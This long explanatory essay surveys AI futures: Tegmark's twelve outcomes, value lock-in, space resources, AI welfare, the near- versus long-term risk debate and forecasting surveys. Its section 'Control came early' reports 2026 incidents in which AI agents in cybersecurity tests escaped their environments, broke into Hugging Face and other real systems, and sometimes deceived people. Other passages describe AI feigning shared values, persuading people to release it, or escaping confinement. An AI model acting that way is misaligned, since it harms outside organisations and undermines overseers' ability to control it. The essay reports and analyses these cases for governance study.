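|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Yes, many | Yes, at least for a while | Property owners, mostly AIs | Some are, some live in squalor |
| Benevolent Dictator | Yes | Yes | One AI, openly | Mostly, though many find life pointless |
| Protector God | Yes | Yes | One AI, in secret | Mostly, because they feel in control |
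| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Probably | People, except that the AI stops them building another | Depends on people |
| Enslaved God | Yes | Yes, unless it escapes | Whoever commands the AI | Depends on who that is |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | One AI | No |
| Descendants | Yes | No, they die out gradually | AIs | Yes, to the last generation |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AIs | Nobody is left |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Not yet | Yes | People, who share everything | Mostly |
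| 1984 | No | Yes | A worldwide surveillance state | Most don't know what they are missing |
| Reversion | Not any more | About 100 million | People with medieval technology | Unclear |
| Self-Destruction | No | No | Nobody | Nobody is left |

The four outcomes at the bottom are on the list because anyone who doesn't want superintelligence has to explain what will prevent it. In 1984, a police state prevents it, and in Reversion, an AI wipes out modern technology and then itself. People in the Egalitarian Utopia have no financial reason to build a superintelligence, but Tegmark doubts that this would stop them for long. Of the eight outcomes with superintelligence, Enslaved God is the only one in which people control it.

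### Three outcomes in detail

The Benevolent Dictator scenario looks attractive. One AI runs the world and has ended poverty, disease and nearly all crime. Its makers had it pursue a subtler idea of human flourishing than reported happiness, which it could have maximized by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, parties, traditional farming and various religions. A few universal rules forbid people to harm each other, make weapons or build a rival AI. Each sector adds its own rules, and someone who breaks one can usually choose between the punishment and leaving for good. Every child learns that other sectors exist and that moving is allowed.

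Tegmark points out that nobody in this world faces a real challenge. Scientists can only rediscover what the AI already knows, and inventors can only make what it would have given them on request. A less obvious problem is that people can leave a bad sector but can't escape a bad universal rule. Everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, sedate or kill them, so those who want a different system keep quiet. If the AI's makers gave it a mistaken idea of flourishing, nobody can correct it.

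In the Enslaved God scenario, people avoid this by confining the AI and using its inventions. Tegmark thinks some researchers aim for this outcome by default. Cautious controllers would use only the inventions they could understand and build themselves, because the others might help the AI escape. They would therefore give up some of the benefits.

They would also have to govern well for a very long time. Suppose each generation of controllers has a 1% chance of handing power to someone who abuses it irreversibly. Over 1,000 years, or 40 generations, the total chance is 33%, and over 10,000 years it is 98%. (Tegmark calculates in the same way that a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of accidental nuclear war becomes 99.995% over 10,000 years.) A small but constant risk is still too high, so each generation would have to reduce it. The Catholic Church is the only organization Tegmark can name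 that has lasted two millennia, and critics accuse it of changing its goals both too much and too little.

In Descendants, AI replaces humanity kindly. Every person gets a charming robot child who learns from them and seems to adopt their values, and birth rates fall until no humans are left. The last generation feels like the luckiest in history. In Conquerors, AI kills everyone. Tegmark observes that the two outcomes may hardly differ over the billions of years that follow. The robot children could be pretending to share their parents' values, and once the parents have died, nobody can hold them to a promise. People's contentment is therefore a poor test of whether things are going well, since they could be content on the way to the worst outcome in the table.

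### What people say they want

Tegmark asked his friends and colleagues which outcome they preferred and found no consensus. Even people with a favorite disliked something about it. He also invited readers to answer online, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people. The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space and which of the twelve outcomes they liked best.

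The survey's respondents selected themselves, and people who look up a survey about superintelligence are probably more excited or frightened by the subject than the average person. The large sample makes the results more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a national poll of Americans, which is better evidence about the public. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated development of advanced AI. The institute ran the poll alongside its own open letter against superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that, because someone can want strict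 rules and still want America to build it first. The poll is also about whether to build superintelligence, so it provides little evidence about what people think should happen afterwards.

### Whose values, and who can change them?

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. Past tyrannies ended partly because dictators died, officials interpreted orders differently, and police could not watch everyone. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these limits. An AI system doesn't age and can compare its current goals with an exact copy of its original ones, and enough copies of the system could watch everybody.

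Choosing the wrong goals for an AI is a setback if people can still revise them, but it may be a permanent mistake if they can't. Aristotle, one of the cleverest people of his time, thought that some people were born to be slaves. A superintelligence built to serve the values of his Athens, with no way to revise them, would still be enforcing slavery today. There is little reason to think that the values of 2026 are free of comparable errors.

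Making the goals easy to revise is dangerous too. A ruler could rewrite them to suit himself, and an AI that was good at persuasion could talk people into releasing it from its duties. So choosing the values also requires deciding who may amend them and how many others have to agree. Constitutions deal with the same problem by making amendments possible but slow. Some rules, such as a ban on torture, may deserve to be permanent, but the people who write them will be tempted to make other rules permanent as well.

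### Who gets the resources of space?

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed surrounding the Sun with structures that would capture all of it. Tegmark says this would supply a trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If AI and robots could build these structures, whoever started first might soon own nearly everything of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a race for these resources among the challenges of an intelligence explosion.

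Existing law would not settle such a race. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other bodies as their territory, but it doesn't clearly say whether a company may keep what it mines there. American law has allowed it since 2015. Ownership hardly matters while mining brings back only a few rocks, but with self-building factories it could decide who is powerful on Earth.

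At this stage, the case for hurrying to decide how to share the galaxies is weak. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. A signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by one light-year annually. The reachable volume therefore falls by 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. A thousand years of debate would put about one in every 5.5 million reachable galaxies out of reach.

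Rivals are a much better reason to rush. Tegmark calculates that a civilization expanding at a tenth of another's speed ends up with a thousandth as many galaxies. Each side would want to launch early and fast, although both would lose almost nothing by waiting if they trusted each other.

Launching early could also cause lock-in. If people sent out probes at 99% of the speed of light and realized ten years later that they had given them the wrong goals, a radio correction would take another 990 years to catch up, and it would work only if the probes obeyed it.

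### What would give life a purpose?

Even a society that shared its income fairly would have to deal with the same boredom as the Benevolent Dictator's subjects. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means that nobody needs to work for money, but people can still bring up children, keep fit, or learn the piano. Deep redundancy means that these activities also lose their point, because a pill keeps people fitter than exercise, a machine can put the skill straight into their brains, and a robot is a better parent.

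Bostrom thinks technology could easily cure the feeling of boredom. Whether a life with nothing useful to do would be good is a separate question. He suggests that people could adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game, and that some natural purposes would remain. For example, if a woman wants her brother to speak at her wedding, a robot with a better speech can't take his place.

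Chess supports the hopeful view, since the game is as popular as ever even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But chess players also have jobs, families and friends who rely on them, so chess doesn't show that a life made up entirely of games would satisfy anyone. Some retired people miss being needed, which is evidence against the hopeful view, though they grew up in a society that judged them by their work.

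Whether people need to be needed affects how much help they should want from a superintelligence. The Protector God lets some preventable suffering happen, because if it cured every disease, people would notice the AI and lose the sense that their efforts matter. That is a terrible choice if artificial purposes are enough. If people do need to be needed, some version of it may be worth accepting, though a parent whose child died of a curable disease would probably disagree.

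### Do people owe AI systems anything?

An AI system that can suffer deserves moral concern, however useful it is to people. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic chance some systems will deserve such concern in the near future. A system might qualify because it is conscious, or because it is an agent that has its own aims and can reflect on them. They don't claim that any existing system qualifies, but they ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies.

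It is difficult to assess whether an AI is conscious. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Some researchers look instead for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, but the theories conflict. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If he is right, making a computer more intelligent would not make it conscious.

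Being wrong about whether AIs can suffer would be serious in either direction. If the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate could suffer and nobody cared, the harm would be enormous. If they couldn't, but people gave them rights anyway, including the vote, a company could create a million new voters in an afternoon. Multiplying the 20 million by a small probability of consciousness doesn't help much, because the copies are alike, so probably either all of them feel something or none do.

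Tegmark considers several ways to make an enslaved AI ethically acceptable. Its designers could leave out emotions, make it enjoy serving people, or let it spend most of its time in a pleasant virtual world of its own. They could also try to build AI with no experiences at all. Such an AI couldn't suffer, but if it escaped and replaced humanity, no one would be left to enjoy the universe. That outcome is also the gravest risk in his Descendants scenario.

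Measures that protect people from AI may harm the AI. Confining a superintelligence to a sealed computer is a sensible precaution if it feels nothing, but it would be solitary confinement if the system has feelings. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims find a moderately strong conflict, since developers also deceive, monitor and alter their systems. Developers can avoid most of the conflict with welfare precautions that lose them very little if the models feel nothing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic allowed some of its models to end persistently abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights of models it retires.

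### What can people leave to better AI?

An aligned superintelligence might be a better philosopher than any person, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that we can't leave all four questions to it. Some challenges will arrive before it can help, and others have solutions that work only in advance, such as an agreement to share power, which the winner of a race has much less reason to sign after winning. They want people to start now on rules for space and for digital beings. Their argument suggests dividing each question roughly like this.

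| Question | Settle early | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Who may change an AI's goals, and how | Which values are best |
| Space | A rule against grabbing resources first | How to divide them |
| Purpose | Very little, if people stay free to change how they live | Nearly everything |
| Moral concern | How to treat systems that might be conscious | Which systems are conscious |

The early decisions mostly keep the later ones open. This requires less agreement than choosing a final answer, because people who disagree about how to divide the galaxies can still agree that nobody should take them this century. But somebody has to enforce that rule, and an authority strong enough to stop every early launch could become permanent. The Gatekeeper, the extreme case, would preserve human control but could also leave humanity stuck in the solar system forever.

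Leaving questions for later also assumes that the AI is aligned and gives good advice on morality. The AI of late 2026 does best on tasks whose answers can be checked, and moral questions are about as far from those as possible. A superintelligence could presumably do better on moral questions, but people might not be able to tell whether its argument was right or merely persuasive.

### Is the distant future easier to predict?

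Tegmark claims that physics makes the distant future in some ways easier to analyze than the near future, partly because of the timescales involved. His twelve outcomes cover 10,000 years, which would take less than half a second if the history of the universe were compressed into a week. Whatever happens in that time, life that keeps improving its technology will eventually reach the same physical limits.

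Physics limits how much energy even a superintelligence could get from matter. A fission reactor converts about 0.08% of its uranium's mass into energy. Nothing can convert more than 100%, so a superintelligence could get at most 1,250 times as much from each kilogram. We can also use physics to show that a proposal isn't absurd. Sunlight could hold up a stationary sheet around the Sun if the sheet weighed less than 0.77 grams per square meter, and a single layer of carbon atoms weighs a thousandth as much.

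These limits only describe what life could do, though. To forecast what it will do, Tegmark has to assume that future life will be ambitious. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that civilizations that don't expand will lose out to those that do. The second argument fits badly with his own view that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Without alien rivals, one decision on Earth not to expand could last, especially if a Gatekeeper enforced it. The first argument is better, but people regularly decide they have enough resources and stop seeking more.

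His claim is therefore right about how much energy, matter and time life could have, but it doesn't cover who would use them or whether anyone would be happy. Two facts from physics help with the four questions. Very little is lost by waiting, and goals sent into space are hard to change.

A skeptic could say that everything else here is speculation, because nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and people in 1726 who tried to plan for 2026 would have wasted their time. The skeptic would be right about details such as the party sector and the robot children, which no one should use as a forecast. Tegmark replies that since people are building the technology, they should ask what they want to happen instead of what will happen, because they are unlikely to get what they want otherwise. But people can't steer towards an outcome if they have no idea which actions lead there.

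A few decisions that affect the distant future have to be made now, and people will make them whether or not they have thought about those effects. Governments are already writing rules on who may own material from space. A company that trains a chatbot this year has to decide how it should answer when a user asks whether it has feelings. Training it to always say no may destroy one of the few clues that could later show it had them.

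## Do the questions arrive in order?

A company that decides this year what its chatbot should say about its own feelings is already working on a question that comes late in Tegmark's sequence. It would be a mistake to leave every question until its stage arrives. Some answers may take so long to prepare that people have to start well before then. A question can also depend on one particular ability, which AI may acquire long before it matches people at everything else.

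### Two camps and four dimensions

Researchers who study AI's effects on society have often split into two camps. One works on "near-term" issues such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on "long-term" ones such as superintelligence, and each has accused the other of neglecting what matters. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels run together four separate choices:

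- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether to study effects on society now or far into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or mainly the largest.

Each choice is a matter of degree. The first two concern time. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, and they often conflict because the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative.

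The table below places two questions on these dimensions: what to do about mortgage software that discriminates, and how people can keep control of AI agents. The second question has two columns because its place has changed since Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote their paper.

| Dimension | Biased mortgage software | Control of AI agents, seen from 2020 | Control of AI agents, seen from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
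| Capabilities | Current | Much more advanced | Current |
| Impacts | Immediate, but some last for decades | Mostly far off | Immediate, and perhaps far off too |
| Certainty | High | Low | High that agents sometimes exceed their limits, low on how often |
| Extremity | Serious for each applicant | Up to human extinction | Small so far, with the same worst case |

The mortgage question seems near-term in everything except how long its effects could last. A family that the software turns down this year may have no house to leave to its children in 2060. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such long-term effects of current AI (they say most of their own work is in this area). Someone who thinks only in terms of the two camps could easily miss these effects, because the near-term camp would look at this year's approval rates and the long-term camp wouldn't look at mortgages.

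The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, because few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern didn't assume superhuman AI was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is also about feasibility, since he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet that nobody had set foot on. Other disputes are ethical, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people not yet born, and no forecast of AI progress would resolve them.

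Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had already called the split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They think people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, because these could affect long-term outcomes. People working on present problems could use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans. Interpretability could serve both groups, because the same methods could help a regulator explain a refused mortgage and help an army find a secret loyalty in a model before buying it.

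### Answers that take years

Suppose that an answer takes ten years to put in place, and that there is a 20% chance that the stage which needs it will arrive within five. People who wait for the stage before they start will be ten years late whenever it comes. Even people who start today will be late at least one time in five, and then by five years or more. (The chance is higher than one in five if the stage might also arrive between the fifth year and the tenth.)

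The same reasoning gives a latest sensible starting date. A government that can accept a 20% risk of being late should find the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 20%, then subtract the time needed to answer the question. In the example, that date is five years away and the answer takes ten years, so the government should have started five years ago. The median forecast doesn't affect this starting date. An expert could put the median at 2060 and still give a 20% chance of arrival by 2031, so a survey like Etzioni's can't show that there is plenty of time.

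Rules can take years to come into force. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* says the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. Its duties for credit software will apply more than three years after that, well over six years after the process began. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described their biased bank in 2011, sixteen years before those duties start. It will have taken this long even though the question was neither distant nor speculative and Europe already had laws against discrimination to build on.

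The AI Act also shows what can go wrong with an early start. When the European Commission proposed it in 2021, the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. If they had finished in 2021, they would have had a law for the wrong kind of AI, and the Centre for Future Generations expected even the finished Act to be difficult to amend. (The Union did manage to postpone parts of it in 2026.)

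This is a good reason to start with the parts of an answer that will be useful however AI develops. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, assumes that nobody yet knows the best way to govern transformative AI and that governments need a long time to build the capacity to do it well. For example, a government can hire engineers who know how to test models before it decides which tests a model must pass. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise reports a common finding among its researchers that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before the crisis does.

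But lead times aren't fixed, and politicians can act much faster when voters are alarmed. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects governments to become far more receptive to drastic measures once AI is visibly disrupting the economy and politics. He expects that period to last for some time before superintelligence arrives, and accepts that his argument fails in a rapid intelligence explosion. On this view, campaigning for a far-reaching law today may waste effort that would succeed later.

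Leicht is probably right about laws, but a law is only part of an answer. Alarm made it possible for regulators to authorize the first Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, within a year of the outbreak, which nobody had done before for a new disease. But some of those vaccines relied on decades of earlier research on messenger RNA, which alarm could not have produced in a year. Similarly, a frightened parliament could ban secret training runs in a week, but it couldn't invent a reliable way to detect them in that time.

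Another argument for waiting is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from newspapers, books and interviews. It holds that for a disaster to happen, people would first have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

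Swoboda and colleagues find the first of these checkpoints much more promising than the others, because a superintelligence could acquire resources or manipulate people to get past the rest. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) Every checkpoint also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. Events in 2026, involving AI much weaker than a superintelligence, provided some evidence on whether people notice.

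### Control came early

Tegmark's question about who is in charge comes after AI has far surpassed people. A smaller version of it came up in the summer of 2026, while experts were still arguing about whether AI had reached human level.

In July, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21 and brought in outside advisers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI blamed failed alignment as much as failed security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning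 signs.

Two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. The account of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented missed warnings that make it look careless, but it could have left out others.

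Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The Indian Express reports that the company found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic attributed these to mistakes in setting up the test environments.

The most detailed public figures come from the *Incident Report* (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Some involved deceiving people, which no one had told the agents to do. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

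Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 rate of about one run in five is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' safety filters, to see the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in that form.

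The test setup explains why the agents were able to exceed their limits better than it explains why they did so. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, and a skeptic could attribute it to the removal of restraints. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions even led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But in other runs, agents exceeded their limits although they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

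Nobody is sure what the agents understood, either, though this makes little difference to the people affected. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". AISI more cautiously calls the behavior potentially deceptive, because it can't yet tell when an agent knew it was dealing with the real world and when it thought it was still in a fictional test.

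Schmidt's assumption held up only moderately well. AISI was able to turn the computers off, stopping all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. Noticing the problem was harder. The unauthorized actions began on July 25, but the alert didn't come until July 28. It came from general security monitoring, since AISI had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. OpenAI took weeks to notice. AISI adds that in several cases the agents narrowly failed, because a person happened to be vigilant.

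AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. Although AISI exists to anticipate such problems, it was not ready when the question came up. Other organizations waiting for a clear sign that AI has reached the next stage are likely to do worse.

The question could arise this early because AI capabilities are uneven. The agents had to be persistent, good with computers and connected to the outside world. They were poor judges of philosophical arguments and couldn't load a dishwasher, but they didn't need those skills. The extreme version of the question, about AI that nobody can switch off, still depends on much more capable systems. But a government that had treated every question about control as a question about superintelligence would have had no plan for July 2026.

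### A question without a stage

Moral status fits the stages even less well, because it may not depend on capability. A chicken can't do algebra, but most people think it is wrong to torture one. If moral status depends on the ability to suffer, a fairly simple AI system might deserve concern while a superintelligence deserved none. If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, the question will never become pressing for any computer. We can't learn which of these is true from a model's time horizon or benchmark scores, so no such result could serve as a signal to start thinking about moral status.

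People already have opinions about how to treat an AI that can suffer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked what humanity should do if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer. About 68% agreed that people must make sure not to cause unnecessary suffering, 57% that they must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and 50% that they must respect their personhood. The question was hypothetical, so these figures don't show how many respondents believed a model could suffer. But they do suggest that if many users believed a chatbot was suffering, its developer would face demands to treat it differently, even if the users were wrong.

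### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

If questions can arrive early, it seems wise to work on many of them at once. But time and money are limited, and some critics think distant dangers already get too much of both. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage to dispute it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that fears of extinction divert policy attention and funding from observable harms, such as bias and lost jobs. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, are more moderate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well.

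The best evidence on whether people are distracted comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines warned of catastrophe from AI, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's praised its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

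Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about one, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. This table shows how those ratings changed. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. A dash marks a result that Hoes and Gilardi don't report.

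| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception, a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, was not quite statistically significant and did not recur in the third. The third experiment had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat of the second, but one drop among six changes is weak evidence of distraction. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

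Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer similar evidence. They found that the public becomes more concerned about AI when messages mention nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. The researchers write campaign messages and work for advocacy and communications organizations, so they have an interest in the subject but also a practical reason to find out what works. If it is this hard to interest people in extinction, the subject is unlikely to be distracting them from concerns about their jobs.

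These results concern what individuals think after reading a few headlines. They don't measure the effect of years of news coverage, or any effect on ministers and research funders. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's work, and cites a rival argument that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, a more cautious claim than the paper's title. The rating scales are another limitation, because a survey respondent can give every danger a ten, but a ministry that gives one team more money has less for the others.

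Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction had distracted politicians and companies from current harms, and found little. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Companies still reacted quickly when a biased product embarrassed them. This is enough to reject the claim that distant dangers have pushed present ones off the agenda, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many bills on current harms California would have passed without the talk of extinction.

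Europe has postponed its rules for hiring and credit software until December 2027, while the AI Act's duties for developers of the most advanced models have applied since August 2025. This timing fits critics' fear that concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms, but officials attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and the burden on business. A better test would follow a regulator's budget and staff over several years to see whether work on discrimination shrank when work on advanced AI grew.

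Work on short-term and long-term AI risks does compete for some resources, even if concern about one doesn't distract people from the other. A regulator with twenty engineers, for example, has to decide how many will inspect banks and how many will work on preventing catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased material from training data may do a lot for fairness but little to prevent a catastrophe. Other work helps with both, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, whether a lender's software has turned down the wrong people or an AI agent has broken into another company's systems. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* warns that if people concerned with short-term risks and people concerned with long-term ones can't discuss these issues properly, both kinds of risk may go unmanaged.

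## How likely is each branch, and how have earlier maps fared?

A regulator dividing twenty engineers between inspecting banks and preventing catastrophes needs some idea of how likely each future is. Neither the OECD nor the British government attaches probabilities to its scenarios, but other organizations publish estimates. Several maps are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Scenarios without probabilities

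Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics for the OECD. Some thought that even superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. Because most had little confidence in their own predictions, Hobbs and colleagues did not assign likelihoods to their four classes of progress, but they do report that the experts expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues.

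The Government Office for Science deliberately doesn't estimate likelihoods in its 2026 report. It argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep, because nobody knows the full range of possibilities. Its scenarios also overlap, and the real future could combine several of them, so five probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense. A department can also test whether its plan would survive the Take-Off scenario without knowing how likely that scenario is.

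The department can't decide how much to spend on protection against Take-Off without estimating how likely it is. Suppose a protective measure costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage, but only in Take-Off. The measure is worth buying if Take-Off is more than 10% likely. An official who gets five scenarios and no probabilities may treat each as 20% likely and buy the measure, although the real chance of Take-Off could be 3% or 40%.

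Equal weights also depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. Take-Off is one of five British scenarios, so it gets 20%, while Progress Accelerates is one of four OECD classes, so it gets 25%. A third British scenario about slow progress would have lowered the weight on Take-Off to 17% without any new evidence about AI.

People assume probabilities even when none are given. When Britain's health department used only the three scenarios with more capable AI, it in effect gave slow progress no weight. Colleagues could have challenged that more easily if someone had written down a probability.

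Some organizations do combine scenarios with estimates. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives probabilities for the next three years. The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute built four scenarios for 2030 and put forecasting questions to a workshop of about 20 people. On average, only five or six of them answered each question, and the organizers warn against treating the results as fully authoritative. Forecasting particular events, such as whether AI will pass a given test by 2030, also avoids the problem of overlapping scenarios.

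### What forecasters expect

The largest regular source of numerical forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests).

In 2025, the institute described three scenarios for 2030. With rapid progress, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. With slow progress, it is a useful assistant that doesn't transform society, and moderate progress lies in between. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress as the closest match to reality in 2030 and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

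These figures are forecasts of how the panel will divide among the three scenarios, but they are easy to misread as the scenarios' probabilities, and some early summaries did report a 23% "chance" of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that AI in 2030 will write superb software and mediocre novels, and still answer 23% because she expects the panel to disagree about which scenario fits. The options also lack a plateau, so someone who expects AI to stall has to count that future as slow progress, even if it falls well short of the slow scenario.

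The panel's AGI forecasts need similar care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) defines AGI as better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that surpassed most lawyers and accountants but was only an average therapist wouldn't qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both views would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so her date for a 50% chance would be later than 2050.

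Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

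Averages also hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A minister who consulted one expert could get a confident answer that the next expert would reject. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

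Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) collected forecasts for Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Its 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. If the five numbers add up to 100%, AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse share the remaining 25.5%. The forecasters put 56.2% on the two worlds in which AI succeeds and civilization recognizably continues, split almost evenly between the good one (Futurama) and the bad one (AI-Dystopia).

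These percentages deserve only modest weight, because nobody can check them until 2050. Forecasters also gain nothing by correctly predicting Paperclipalypse, because humanity would be extinct. And because people disagree about which futures are good, part of the gap between Futurama and AI-Dystopia may reflect forecasters' values rather than what they expect to happen.

### Why a detailed story seems too likely

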